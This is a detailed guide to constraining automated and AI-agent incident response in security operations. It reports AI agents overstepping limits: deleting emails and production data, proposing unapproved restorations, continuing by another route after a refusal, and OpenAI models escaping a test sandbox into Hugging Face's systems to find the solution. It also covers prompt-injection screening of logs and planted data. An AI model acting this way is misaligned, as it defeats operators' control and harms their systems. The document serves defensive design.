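Some risk remains even with these precautions. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, of which 100 do not run Defender, and ransomware on the domain controller can encrypt 50 machines a minute. If the intruders start with the unprotected machines, they will encrypt all 100 in two minutes, probably before the administrator on duty has read the alert.

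The milder steps may also fail if an intruder has full control of the domain controller. To disable an account in a company's own login system, Microsoft needs a sensor on that machine. The sensor acts by default through the machine's own system account, and the intruder may be able to interfere with it. A company that considers this risk too great could let software fully isolate a domain controller when another is ready to take over its logins, but it would need to test the takeover first.

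### Striking back

Suppose the software traces the ransomware to a server on the internet. It could break into that server to delete stolen files or shut down the attacker's tools, often called hacking back. A manager's approval would not make this legal, because the manager has no authority over someone else's computer.

In Britain, the main obstacle is the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Four of its offences are relevant:

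| Offence | What it covers | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | Using a computer to gain access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised | 2 years |
| Section 3 | A knowingly unauthorised act meant to impair a computer or block access to its data, or reckless about doing so | 10 years |
| Section 3ZA | A knowingly unauthorised act that causes or seriously risks grave damage to human welfare, the environment, an economy or national security, through intent or recklessness | 14 years, or life in the worst cases |
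| Section 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining tools for any of these offences | 2 years |

Automating a counterattack is unlikely to protect anyone from liability. Under sections 3 and 3ZA, doing an act includes causing it to be done, so a person who sets software to attack intruders' servers could be liable for what it does unattended. Temporary impairment counts under section 3, so switching a server off for an hour is legally no safer than wiping it. The law can also apply when the server is abroad, if the person responsible was in the UK. A company that sold an automatic counterattack product might commit an offence under section 3A before any customer used it.

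Criminals often work through other people's compromised computers, so the server sending the ransomware's commands could belong to a medical clinic. Section 3ZA counts the disruption of health services as damage to human welfare, so a reckless counterattack that seriously disrupted the clinic could lead to a much longer sentence than looking at the server's files would.

Critics in Parliament and the security industry think the Act is too broad. In a February 2026 debate, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*, an MP argued that it fails to distinguish malicious attackers from security professionals acting in the public interest. The government has promised a legal defence for researchers, but people briefed on the plans told The Record that it would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*).

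Under the plans as of May 2026, researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, hold an accreditation that only about 300 people had, and do the work personally. The government had not addressed whether an AI agent's work could qualify. The plans would not allow a company to break into an attacker's server, even to study the attack.

The Record also reports that one researcher told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told the researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Even if the officer was right, it would be reckless to program software to commit offences on the assumption that nobody will prosecute.

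In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act sets similar limits. Under the text published by GovInfo, the government's document service, it is a crime to knowingly send code or a command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation, or to intentionally access one without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. The term "protected computer" covers nearly any computer connected to the internet. Wiping an attacker's server is still not legal under American law, although British firms complain that it is less restrictive for researchers.

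The IT Law Wiki notes that the American law does not apply to lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies. A company can therefore pass the server's address to the police and block that address on its own network. It can also act on other organisations' computers if they have agreed, as the customers of a managed security provider do. The ban should therefore cover any computer whose owner has not given permission, which is simpler to check than whether the computer belongs to an attacker.

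### Industrial safety systems

A wrong response can injure people when it affects operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations. Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, which uses sensors, decision logic and devices such as valves to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a set limit. For example, it might cut off a boiler's fuel when the pressure gets too high. This safety system is automatic and more important than automated security responses, which are forbidden here so that they don't interfere with it.

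NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Special Publication 800-82, Revision 3) is the standard American reference. It states that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable" (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). This is close to an absolute ban, but plant operators still have to work out which measures impair safety. The guide is voluntary for organisations outside government, though some industries, such as electricity, have their own binding rules.

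The guide does not forbid automated responses. Stouffer and colleagues advise organisations to consider how automatic blocking could affect the plant before installing it, and suggest some may want to put it at the boundary with the office network, away from the equipment. They accept that stopping an attack may require shutting down a process or disconnecting communications. For remote sites without permanent staff, they suggest that operators may need a way to shut down or disconnect equipment from a distance.

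Isolating a machine is riskier in a plant than in an office because industrial equipment often goes into a safe state when something fails, and a lost network connection can trigger this. Software that isolated one suspicious computer could therefore stop a production line. The stop should be safe if the engineers designed it well, but it could ruin whatever the line was making. Stouffer and colleagues recommend defining in advance how far equipment can keep operating with reduced or lost communications. The SOC could also use this information to determine how much it can safely cut off.

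They also advise separating safety systems from ordinary controls as much as the risk warrants. Some newer designs combine the two, which could let an intruder who takes over the controls reach the safety system as well. A security agent with permission to change the controls might also be able to reach the safety system, even if nobody meant to give it that access.

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025 by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, advises that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The advice concerns physical safety, so it would not rule out using a language model to close email alerts at a plant's head office.

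The agencies' advice on control is less strict. They tell operators to limit, rather than forbid, AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them. They also want a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI fails. The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements, so a plant that wants a firm prohibition has to write its own.

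CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer a design in which the plant sends data out to an AI system that has no permanent connection back in. This would make such a prohibition easier to keep. An agent that receives only this data could warn that an intruder controls a pump, but a control-room operator, who can see whether it is safe to stop the pump, would have to decide what to do.

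## Enforcing limits outside the AI model

If a plant only sends data out to an AI system, the AI can't control the plant's pumps, whatever commands it produces. A SOC's agent usually needs to act, so the SOC has to allow some actions and block others. An organisation can set these limits in four places: the model's instructions, a policy verifier, the permissions of the account the software uses, and the set of tools the software has. A policy verifier is fixed code outside the model that checks each proposed action against rules and removes or holds any that break them.

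Suppose a company wants to stop an AI agent from deleting the payroll server's backups.

| Where the limit is | What it looks like | What must fail before the agent deletes the backups |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Never delete backups" in the text the model reads | The model ignores, misreads or loses the instruction |
| Policy verifier | Code that rejects requests to delete backups | The model proposes the deletion, and the verifier lacks the right rule, has the wrong facts or isn't on the route the agent takes |
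| Account permissions | An account that the backup system doesn't allow to delete anything | The agent attempts the deletion, and its account has too much power or it has found another login |
| No tool | No function for deleting backups | The agent uses another tool that has the same effect |

If an instruction to the model is the only limit, one error by the model is enough to allow a forbidden action. Limits enforced outside the model usually fail only if a person has also made a mistake, such as leaving out a rule or granting too much access, and people can look for those mistakes before an attack.

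### Limits in the instructions

Instructions can fail even without an attacker. The programmer Simon Willison cites the case of Summer Yue, who asked an email agent to suggest what to delete from her inbox but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, and the condensed version left out her instruction to wait. The agent kept running commands to clear old emails while she sent three messages telling it to stop.

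*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls policies that rely on the model's cooperation "Pretty Please" policies and advises against them where hard enforcement is possible.

Instructions can still prevent many violations. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in simulated business systems, with requests designed to make it break a rule such as a limit on transfers. Without the policy in its prompt, the model broke a rule in 98.5 per cent of these cases. That rate was high by design, because the researchers built the test from violations by an agent that hadn't seen the policy. With the policy in the prompt, the rate fell to 14.8 per cent, though the model also refused 8.8 per cent of harmless requests.

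An improvement of that size would save reviewers a lot of work, but a limit that fails for one hostile request in seven is far too weak to protect the only copy of a company's records.

### SOCpilot's test of policy prompts

Adding the policy can also make matters worse. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 200 closed incidents from one financial-sector SOC. Each model drafted two response plans per incident, one with a short set of rules in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans.

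The plans could include five actions: collecting evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrators' passwords, blocking an outside address and restoring a machine. Isolation and restoration needed approval, and the list of actions included this requirement even when the prompt left out the rules. A plan counted as breaking the rules if it included either action without recorded approval.

| | Without the rules in the prompt | With the rules in the prompt |
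|---|---|---|
| Claude plans that broke a rule | 36% | 87% |
| GPT plans that broke a rule | 54% | 47% |
| Unapproved restorations proposed by Claude | 65 | 173 |
| Unapproved restorations proposed by GPT | 104 | 89 |
| Unapproved isolations proposed by Claude | 8 | 9 |
| Unapproved isolations proposed by GPT | 9 | 9 |

The rules made little difference to GPT, but Claude proposed well over twice as many restorations when its prompt included them. The study did not establish why, but rules about restoring machines may have made Claude more likely to suggest restoring them. Three reruns of the experiment gave nearly the same overall results, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

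The definition of a violation is strict, however. Software is supposed to propose actions that need approval and then wait, and none of these plans ran. The 87 per cent figure therefore means the model often recommended a drastic step that nobody had yet approved, and a manager might have agreed to some of those steps. Both models were also out of date by late 2026, so the result is a poor basis for predicting what a newer model will do. It is still a good reason to test a prompt before and after adding a policy to it.

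### How the verifier repairs a plan

The verifier in *SOCpilot* goes through each plan in three passes. Barbieri and colleagues illustrate them with a plan whose only step is to restore a machine. The machine could be the payroll server, for example.

1. The first pass adds any mandatory step that the plan lacks. None applies here.
2. The second pass checks the order of the steps. A rule requires the SOC to collect evidence before restoring a machine, so the verifier inserts evidence collection ahead of the restoration and records a violation.
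3. The third pass checks approvals. The restoration has none, so the verifier removes it and records a second violation.

The repaired plan only collects evidence, and a manager can approve the restoration later. The order of the passes matters because, if the verifier had removed the restoration first, the evidence rule would have had nothing to apply to and the repaired plan would have been empty.

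This example is only an illustration, because no real plan triggered the evidence rule. A rule that made containment mandatory for one kind of attack never applied either. Only the two approval rules applied, so the study provides no evidence about how well the verifier reorders or completes models' plans. The researchers separately ran 18 candidate rules on the same incidents, and 17 took effect. That check shows the code can handle richer rules, but it doesn't measure whether they improve a model's plans.

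Across the 800 plans, the verifier removed 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). No plan lost a task that analysts had performed in the same incident, but the method made this almost certain, so the result is not strong evidence that the verifier removes only what nobody needs. The analysts' records contained no restorations, so deleting one could never remove a task they had performed. The verifier also removed exactly as many isolations as the models had proposed without a matching isolation by an analyst.

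The comparison with human analysts has a similar weakness. The researchers found no rule violations by the analysts in the 200 incidents, but they had no approval logs for them and inferred approvals from the record of completed tasks. An analyst who isolated a server without asking anyone would probably have counted as compliant.

The verifier can also hold an action for a person to review instead of removing it. Holding suits actions that need approval, because the manager may approve them, while prohibited actions are better removed. For Claude with the rules in its prompt, however, the verifier would have held 182 actions over 200 incidents, or nearly one per incident. Analysts had also taken 67 per cent of the actions that would have been proposed with holding, compared with 93 per cent with removal. That many doubtful requests would add to approval fatigue.

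The study had no independent measure of each machine's importance because its data used the incident's severity instead. Its approval rules are therefore the same for a clerk's laptop and a payroll server, and a SOC that adopted them unchanged would have to wake someone to approve isolating the laptop.

### What a verifier needs to know

A verifier that checks an action's target shouldn't rely on the agent's description of it, which may be wrong. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into fixed checks. These checks use only facts from tool results and users' messages, never the model's claims. In a SOC, such a check would look up the target server in the inventory.

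Fixed checks are also fast. Those in *NOMOS* take microseconds, whereas using a second language model as the verifier lengthened the average test run by 74 per cent.

Checks against live data catch mistakes that otherwise go unnoticed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested agents on tasks such as changing travel bookings. With a cheap model, in 78 per cent of the failures the agent left the records in a wrong state and no tool reported an error. Four fixed checks, which read the database before allowing a change, raised the share of tasks done correctly from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. More than half of the tasks still failed, because the model doesn't necessarily find the correct action after a check blocks a wrong one.

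Fixed rules can also be wrong, and a wrong rule causes the same error every time it applies. *ToolGuardian* (2026) acknowledges this about its own rules and recommends several kinds of test, including mutation tests, in which someone deliberately damages a rule to see whether the other tests detect the change. For example, a SOC could reverse its rule that actions on servers need approval, then run its usual tests. If they all pass, none of them checks that rule.

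Some policies, such as "do not interrupt urgent work", are hard to write as code. A company could use a second model to judge whether an action complies with them. Shang and colleagues trained one that let through rule-breaking actions in 8.2 per cent of the hostile cases and blocked something in 7.5 per cent of the harmless ones. That is better than relying on the first model's instructions, but the error rate is still too high to enforce a ban. The researchers note that an organisation with complete fixed checks can use those directly.

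### Account permissions

Even if the model proposes deleting the backups and the verifier misses it, the backup system can reject the deletion because the agent's account has no permission to delete anything. Security teams call giving each account only the access its work requires "least privilege". It protects against mistakes as well as attacks, and it applies to every request made through that account.

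The joint guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners gives an example of what happens without such limits. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account did everything. A SOC agent would be an even more valuable target if its account could isolate any machine in the company.

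Companies often don't know how much an account can do. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted production data belonging to the software company PocketOS. The agent used an access token that PocketOS had created only for adding and removing web domains, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. The token could also delete stored data, and the company said its cloud provider, Railway, had given no warning of this.

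Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely. Such a delay protects backups even when every other limit has failed, if someone notices the deletion in time.

Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, caused an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Amazon denied this and told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Both accounts could be true, since a role with too many permissions lets either a person or an agent do damage. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

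Permissions can enforce an approval gate too. The joint guidance recommends "just-in-time" credentials for high-impact actions, issued only when an agent needs them. If the manager approves isolating the payroll server, the agent could receive a login that works for ten minutes, only on that server and only for isolating it. If the manager refuses, the agent gets no login. This would help with a problem one interviewee described in *Let the Agent Do It?*, where an agent carried on by another route after a refusal.

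### Leaving out the tool

A company can go further and give the agent no tool for the forbidden action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code removes a tool from what the model sees if an administrator bans it entirely. If the ban covers only some uses, the tool stays available and Claude Code blocks matching attempts. Claude Code applies bans first, then rules that require approval, then permissions, so a narrow permission can't create an exception to a broad ban. The same order would suit the three tiers in a SOC.

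Removing a tool prevents an action only if no other tool can perform it. An agent with no tool for deleting backups may still be able to delete them if it has unrestricted access to the command line. The University of Vermont warns its staff that Claude Code can reach files through both its file tools and the command line, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. Anthropic cautions that rules based on the wording of a command are not a security boundary, and recommends a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network however the command is worded.

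Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, avoid this by never letting the model write a command. It picks from a short list of intents: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prepared script. It also supplies a detail such as the address. Fixed code then makes three checks:

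1. The intent is on the list.
2. The detail has the right format, such as that of a valid internet address.
3. The finished command uses an approved program and contains nothing on a list of dangerous patterns.

The fixed code builds the command from a template, and software on the affected machine runs it. The model can't restore a server or isolate a domain controller unless someone has prepared a script for it. The list of actions is still broader than it needs to be, since it includes deleting files as well as quarantining them.

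### Screening what the model reads

The same system has a separate layer that is meant to keep hostile text away from the main model. One model call checks each log entry for hidden instructions before it reaches the main model, and another checks the main model's answer for sensitive data. Koutidis and colleagues tested this layer on 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines.

| | Model alone | With screening |
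|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs detected | 25% | 94.5% |
| Ordinary log lines wrongly blocked | 0 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Median time per request | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |

Most of the delay comes from an ordinary request now needing three model calls, each much longer than the original call. The researchers ran everything on one Apple computer, so faster hardware would help. A fourteen-second wait matters little when a person has to approve the action anyway, but it would be too long for a check on every login. Using a small, fast model as a first filter cut the median time to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58 per cent.

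The 94.5 per cent figure probably overstates the protection against a determined attacker. The hostile inputs came from public collections of prompts written to make chatbots misbehave, and few of those would have been aimed at a SOC. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 5.5 per cent chance of getting past the screen, at least one of 20 attempts would get through about two-thirds of the time. The fixed checks on actions matter because they still apply when the screen fails.

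### A permitted action on the wrong target

A command can pass fixed checks even when its target is wrong. Suppose the model proposes blocking the address of the bank that processes the company's payroll. The proposal passes all three checks because blocking is on the list of allowed actions, the address is valid and the command is safe to run, but the block delays salaries. In the tests by Shang and colleagues, every violation used a tool the agent was allowed to use.

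Cloudflare, which provides hosting and other internet services, had an accident of this kind without any AI involved. On 6 February 2025, an employee responding to a report of a phishing site on Cloudflare's storage service disabled the gateway to the whole service instead of the one site (Cloudflare, 2025). Disabling a product was an available response to such reports. Every customer operation on the storage service failed for 59 minutes.

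The software let this happen because it didn't recognise the target as one of Cloudflare's own accounts. It took half an hour to find the cause, and then the tool for turning the service back on didn't work because it depended on that service. Analysts may have the same problem if their logins depend on a domain controller that has been isolated.

Cloudflare has since put a check in the interface that carries out these commands, so it applies no matter which tool sends them. It also took the option to disable products off the abuse team's screen until it has better safeguards, and planned to require a second person's approval for unusual cases. The company said it wanted to stop relying on training and process, which guide people much as instructions guide a model.

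The constrained-action system sometimes chose the wrong target or action in a live test. Koutidis and colleagues sent it 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and it proposed 41 actions, including 36 correct address blocks. All 41 required approval, and none ran. In one case the system correctly chose to stop a process but took the target from the wrong part of the alert. The format check would have rejected that command.

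In the other four proposals, the system chose to block an address when it should have disabled a stolen account. The researchers count these as contained because blocking an address is on the approved list. A short list limits the damage a wrong choice can do, but the fixed checks would still have let these four actions run, and the intruder would have kept the account.

Attackers can also plant misleading data to provoke a response against a harmless machine or address. None of the four limits will stop this if the software is allowed to take that action on that target. Screening for hidden instructions may not help either, because false data doesn't have to contain instructions.

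If an attacker controls at least one source of logs but not the central server, as Koutidis and colleagues assume, the software should not take containment action against anything important because of one log source alone. The verifier could require confirmation from a source that the attacker is unlikely to control, such as the EDR software on another machine. It can also protect listed targets, such as the bank's address, and apply the action cap. Some false evidence will still get through, so the safest automatic actions are those that do little harm even when an attacker has chosen the target.

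### Combining the limits

Different tiers need different combinations of limits.

| Action | Main limit | Second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the payroll server's backups (prohibited to software) | The agent has no tool for it | The agent's account can't delete backups |
| Isolate the payroll server (approval-gated) | The agent gets a suitable login only after approval | The verifier checks that the target is the one the manager approved |
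| Isolate an office laptop (automatic) | The verifier looks up the machine and applies the action cap | The agent's account can isolate only workstations |

Instructions can support the other limits by leaving them fewer proposals to stop, provided the SOC has tested whether the instructions have this effect.

Two limits are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. If a model follows a rule in 85 per cent of hostile cases and the verifier misses 2 per cent of the remaining proposals, only 0.3 per cent of hostile cases get past both. But if the inventory wrongly lists the payroll server as a workstation, and both the verifier and the account's permissions rely on that label, both limits fail. The server team could prevent this by setting the permissions on its own machines without using the inventory.

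The company also has to decide what happens when the verifier stops working. The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default. That is clearly right for approval-gated and prohibited actions. For the laptop, it means ransomware could spread while the verifier is down, so the EDR software should be able to isolate ordinary workstations without the agent. The SOC can test this by switching off the verifier in a drill and checking that a test laptop still gets isolated and that a test server doesn't.

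## Moving an action from one tier to another

A company should decide in advance who can move an action from one tier to another and what evidence they need. If analysts have approved almost every request to isolate an office laptop for six months, someone will propose dropping the approval step. A manager may also want an automatic action switched off within hours of it going wrong.

### Who sets the tiers

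The 2025 guidance on SIEM and SOAR platforms from ASD's ACSC and its international partners lists four types of specialists a company may need before it automates responses. Security professionals identify which parts of a response to automate, and platform engineers design the automation. Developers assess how it could affect software the company built itself, and lawyers or compliance staff look for legal and regulatory consequences. For the payroll server, a developer might know that the payroll program corrupts its files if it loses its network connection during a pay run, and a lawyer would know what the company owes its staff if salaries are late.

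The list leaves out the person who runs the service. For a payroll server, that is the payroll manager, who knows the consequences of an hour offline better than any of the four on the list and should be able to veto automatic isolation of the server.

The guidance also calls for one accountable "System Owner", who belongs to the team that maintains the platform and authorises changes to it. The owner should sit on the board that approves changes to the company's systems, and so hear about a new server before it goes into service. But someone who runs a platform has an incentive to judge it favourably, which is another argument for requiring the payroll manager's agreement.

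Someone also has to answer for mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, 2026 guidance from the ACSC's parent agency, states that accountability should remain with the human cyber defender, but this leaves open which human. An analyst who approved an isolation can fairly answer for it if they had the authority, evidence and time to refuse. Nobody on shift decides to take an automatic action, so the person who put it in the automatic tier should answer for it. The six agencies' joint guidance requires this to be a person, not the AI system. A signed record of the action, its permitted targets, its cap and the evidence for the decision would identify that person.

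Analysts need to know the policy too. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 50 per cent of senior security leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36 per cent of practitioners. The two groups did not necessarily work for the same organisations, but the gap is wide enough that a manager should check whether night-shift analysts can find the list of tiers.

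Some companies should not automate responses yet. According to ASD's ACSC, SOAR platforms are usually unsuitable for "immature environments", meaning those with no SIEM, a newly installed one, or no experienced security team. In such environments, the software may misclassify ordinary behaviour as an attack and disrupt services. But a company with no experienced team is also the least able to respond by hand at 3 a.m. The warning applies best to playbooks that a company has to design and maintain itself. A small firm could still reasonably use its EDR product's built-in isolation for workstations, or pay a provider to respond.

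### From trial running to automatic action

Promoting laptop isolation from approval-gated to automatic could take five steps:

1. The software runs in trial mode, recording which laptops it would have isolated without isolating any.
2. Reviewers compare the record with what analysts decided and with what later turned out to be true.
3. The software proposes real isolations, and an analyst approves or refuses each one.
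4. The software isolates laptops by itself in one office, with a low cap and a helpdesk that can release them.
5. The company adds more offices, one group at a time, and checks the results before each addition.

Each entry in the trial record should include the evidence, the target, the proposed action, and the versions of the model and rules that produced it. Reviewers should also look for attacks that the software missed, since a record of its proposals alone can't reveal them. In Bromiley's survey, 41 per cent of organisations ran AI analyses in parallel with traditional systems, but only 25 per cent tracked the share of real threats that the AI caught, and 17 per cent tracked its false-positive rate.

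Trial running can't measure the harm a wrong isolation does, because nothing happens to the laptop. It also can't show whether a correct isolation would have stopped the attack. The approval stage fills some of these gaps, because analysts find out whether the command works on a laptop that uses a virtual private network, how long a release takes, and whether the machine's owner could keep working.

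Starting the trial during the first office's working hours is safest, because people notice mistakes quickly, but most ransomware arrives outside working hours. A company that never extends the trial to nights will lack automation when it needs it most.

Extending an automatic action from laptops in one office to laptops in another is a small step, but extending it to servers is a new decision that needs a separate record of how the action performs on them. A good record should not make an action automatic if the company has forbidden software to take it, because the ban exists to prevent mistakes too damaging to learn from. The ban should change only if the reason for it changes, for example if the company installs a second domain controller and proves in a drill that it can take over every login.

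### How many correct cases are enough

If the true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

For small error rates, this gives e ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no errors in 300 cases, the bound is about 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and a single error raises the number needed by more than half.

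| Upper bound on the error rate | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error | Time at four cases a week, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 7 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 17 months |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,740 | 14 years |

Requiring 300 cases with no errors is strict, since software with a true error rate of only 0.2 per cent would fail nearly half the time. Errors still have to stay in the count, because if a company starts again after each one, even poor software will eventually produce 300 correct cases in a row.

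The highest error rate a company can accept depends on the costs of acting and asking, and need not be 1 per cent. With the invented figures used earlier, isolating a laptop at once is cheaper than asking whenever the chance of an attack is above 4 per cent, so on cost alone the company could tolerate an error rate of up to 96 per cent. In practice, the limit is the error rate its staff will put up with, which is far lower.

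For the payroll server, the break-even error rate was 50 per cent, and five cases with no errors would put the bound below it. That test is too easy. If prompt isolation saves only a tenth of the assumed $1 million, the break-even rate falls to 9 per cent and the company needs 32 cases with no errors, which would take 16 years at two proposals a year. For rare actions on important machines, a record of real cases will probably never justify promotion by itself.

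The assumption that proposals are independent is the most likely to fail. If each faulty rule or intrusion produces ten proposals, 300 proposals amount to about 30 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. Reviewers should therefore count each incident once, however many machines it affects.

### Agreement with analysts

The calculation also assumes that someone knows which cases were errors. The easiest way to score a trial is to count how often the analysts agreed with the software, but the analysts may be wrong.

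Suppose the software proposes 100 isolations and 90 are correct. Suppose also that analysts who can't see the proposals do as well as those without AI in Bono's phishing trial. They would then reach the same verdict as the software in 82 per cent of the cases it got right and 48 per cent of those it got wrong.

| | Analysts agree | Analysts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The software is right | 74 | 16 |
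| The software is wrong | 5 | 5 |

The software would agree with the analysts 79 per cent of the time, even though 90 per cent of its proposals were correct. The analysts' mistakes would cause most of the disagreements, and the analysts would also agree with half of the software's errors.

A third person should therefore settle each disagreement using later evidence, such as a full examination of the laptop or a conversation with its owner. That person should also check a random sample of the agreements.

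A SIEM builds a baseline of normal network activity over several weeks or more. ASD's ACSC warns that if an intruder is already inside, the baseline may include the intruder's activity as normal. Analysts who learned the network during the same weeks could make the same mistake. The guidance recommends checking that activity is normal while building the baseline, and hunting for intruders whose activity may already be part of it.

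### When the record stops counting

A track record applies to one version of the software on one network. If a vendor replaces the underlying model, the 300 correct cases show only how the old model performed. With monthly updates and four proposals a week, each version would make only about 17 proposals before being replaced. Even if all 17 were correct, its true error rate could be as high as 16 per cent.

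Replaying old cases through the new version helps reviewers find changes in its behavior. If it proposes the same action in 298 of 300 cases, they can look closely at the other two. But a replay covers only the kinds of attack the company has already seen, and the vendor may have tuned the new version on similar cases. It is safer to keep using the old version while the new one runs in trial mode. Many cloud products don't allow this, but the company can instead lower the action cap for a few weeks after each update.

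Changes to the network also make the record less reliable. A merger may bring in hundreds of laptops with unfamiliar software, and a new payroll system may start deleting old backups every night. ASD's ACSC points out that a failed query often returns nothing, which staff can mistake for there being nothing to report. A detector that stops raising alerts after a change may look more accurate because it raises no false alarms.

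Some events should send an action back a tier without a meeting:

| What happens | What changes |
|---|---|
| One wrong action does serious harm | That action needs approval on that kind of target while someone investigates |
| Four or more errors occur in 100 actions, when the company expected one | The same |
| The release command fails, or nobody can staff the helpdesk | The action needs approval until a test release succeeds |
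| A source of evidence stops sending logs | Actions that rely on it need approval |
| An intruder may control the agent | The agent loses all its permissions, and simpler tools take over |

The second trigger is unlikely to be a false alarm. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, four or more errors would occur in only about 2 per cent of batches of 100.

Promoting an action can wait for several signatures, but the analyst on duty should be able to demote one alone and explain later. An intruder could exploit this by planting evidence that triggers one embarrassing automatic isolation of a machine, then attacking once the company has switched off automatic isolation everywhere. Limiting the demotion to the faulty rule or the affected machines leaves the intruder less to gain.

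Restoring an action to the automatic tier should require more than a week without problems. The Australian Signals Directorate advises using AI to help verify the integrity and expected behaviour of AI models before re-enabling autonomous functions during recovery from an incident. The AI doing the checking could have the same fault as the model it checks, so it would be wise to include some fixed tests.

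### Gradual autonomy and faster attacks

In its 2026 advice, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends a gradual approach, with autonomous actions limited to ones that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It also tells organisations to test AI tools in their own environment before relying on them, because a vendor's claims and demonstrations are not enough, and to keep checking for declining accuracy afterwards.

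The same list calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Read strictly, that includes isolating a laptop, which changes its state. But under the guidance, AI could also run several response playbooks at machine speed during simultaneous incidents, while people oversee high-impact decisions. Software can therefore probably isolate a laptop for a limited time without approval.

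The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) is more explicit about moving between tiers. In a notice of 24 July 2026, it advises organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and increase autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". It also advises them to set approval points for riskier activities and to be able to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions.

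The notice followed a test in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the solution to the test. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that restrict such activity in ordinary use. Still, the incident is a reason to judge an agent by everything its permissions allow, because an agent with a long record of isolating laptops sensibly may still take an unexpected route to some other goal.

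Neither document specifies the error rate or number of cases that would justify promotion. "Confidence" alone is a poor guide, because people grow confident in software when nobody complains about it.

The argument for moving faster is that attacks continue during the trial. ASD's ACSC lists matching the speed of automated attacks among the benefits of SOAR, and with an average breakout time of 29 minutes, a slow approval can come too late. Suppose the software proposes four laptop isolations a week and nine in ten are correct. On the earlier figures, waiting for approval allows $10,000 of damage in each real attack, or $36,000 a week, while acting at once would cost $200 a week in wrongful isolations. Requiring approval for the 75 weeks needed to collect 300 cases would therefore cost about $2.7 million to avoid $15,000 of disruption.

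Those figures are invented, and they don't account for a faulty rule that isolates every laptop at once, which is why the cap matters. But they suggest that a company should promote laptop isolation after weeks of good results rather than wait for 300 cases. The argument is much weaker for the payroll server, because wrongly isolating it costs $200,000 on the earlier figures, compared with $500 for a laptop.

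Deciding whether to move an action to another tier is hardest for a domain controller, where delay and mistakes can both do serious damage and real cases are too rare to build a record. Exercises can supply some evidence. ASD's ACSC recommends regular tests with well-known attack techniques, including changes to the login system, and occasional tests with new ones. To learn about false alarms, the testers should also stage harmless events that look suspicious, such as a contractor creating an administrator account at night. If software passes 30 varied exercises, there is some reason to trust it with partial containment, though real intruders may do things the testers didn't think of.

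### What organisations let software do alone

Surveys suggest that most organisations automate some of their response but keep people involved in much of it. SANS, the training organisation, published three surveys between December 2025 and July 2026. Lemon (2025), in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, asked about automated response in general. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked 444 practitioners about AI in SOCs, and Bromiley asked 536 people about AI in security more widely. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) has the question closest to the three tiers, but the company sells software that responds to attacks by itself.

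| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Have you integrated automated response? | Fully 13%, partly 66%, not at all 15% |
| Crowley | Is AI a defined part of SOC operations? | Yes 36%, used but not part of the defined workflow 43% |
| Bromiley | How mature is your AI deployment? | "Fully autonomous" with very little oversight, 7% of those using AI |
| Darktrace | How much autonomy does AI have in your SOC? | Takes some remediation actions alone 14%, acts with approval 70%, only recommends 13% |

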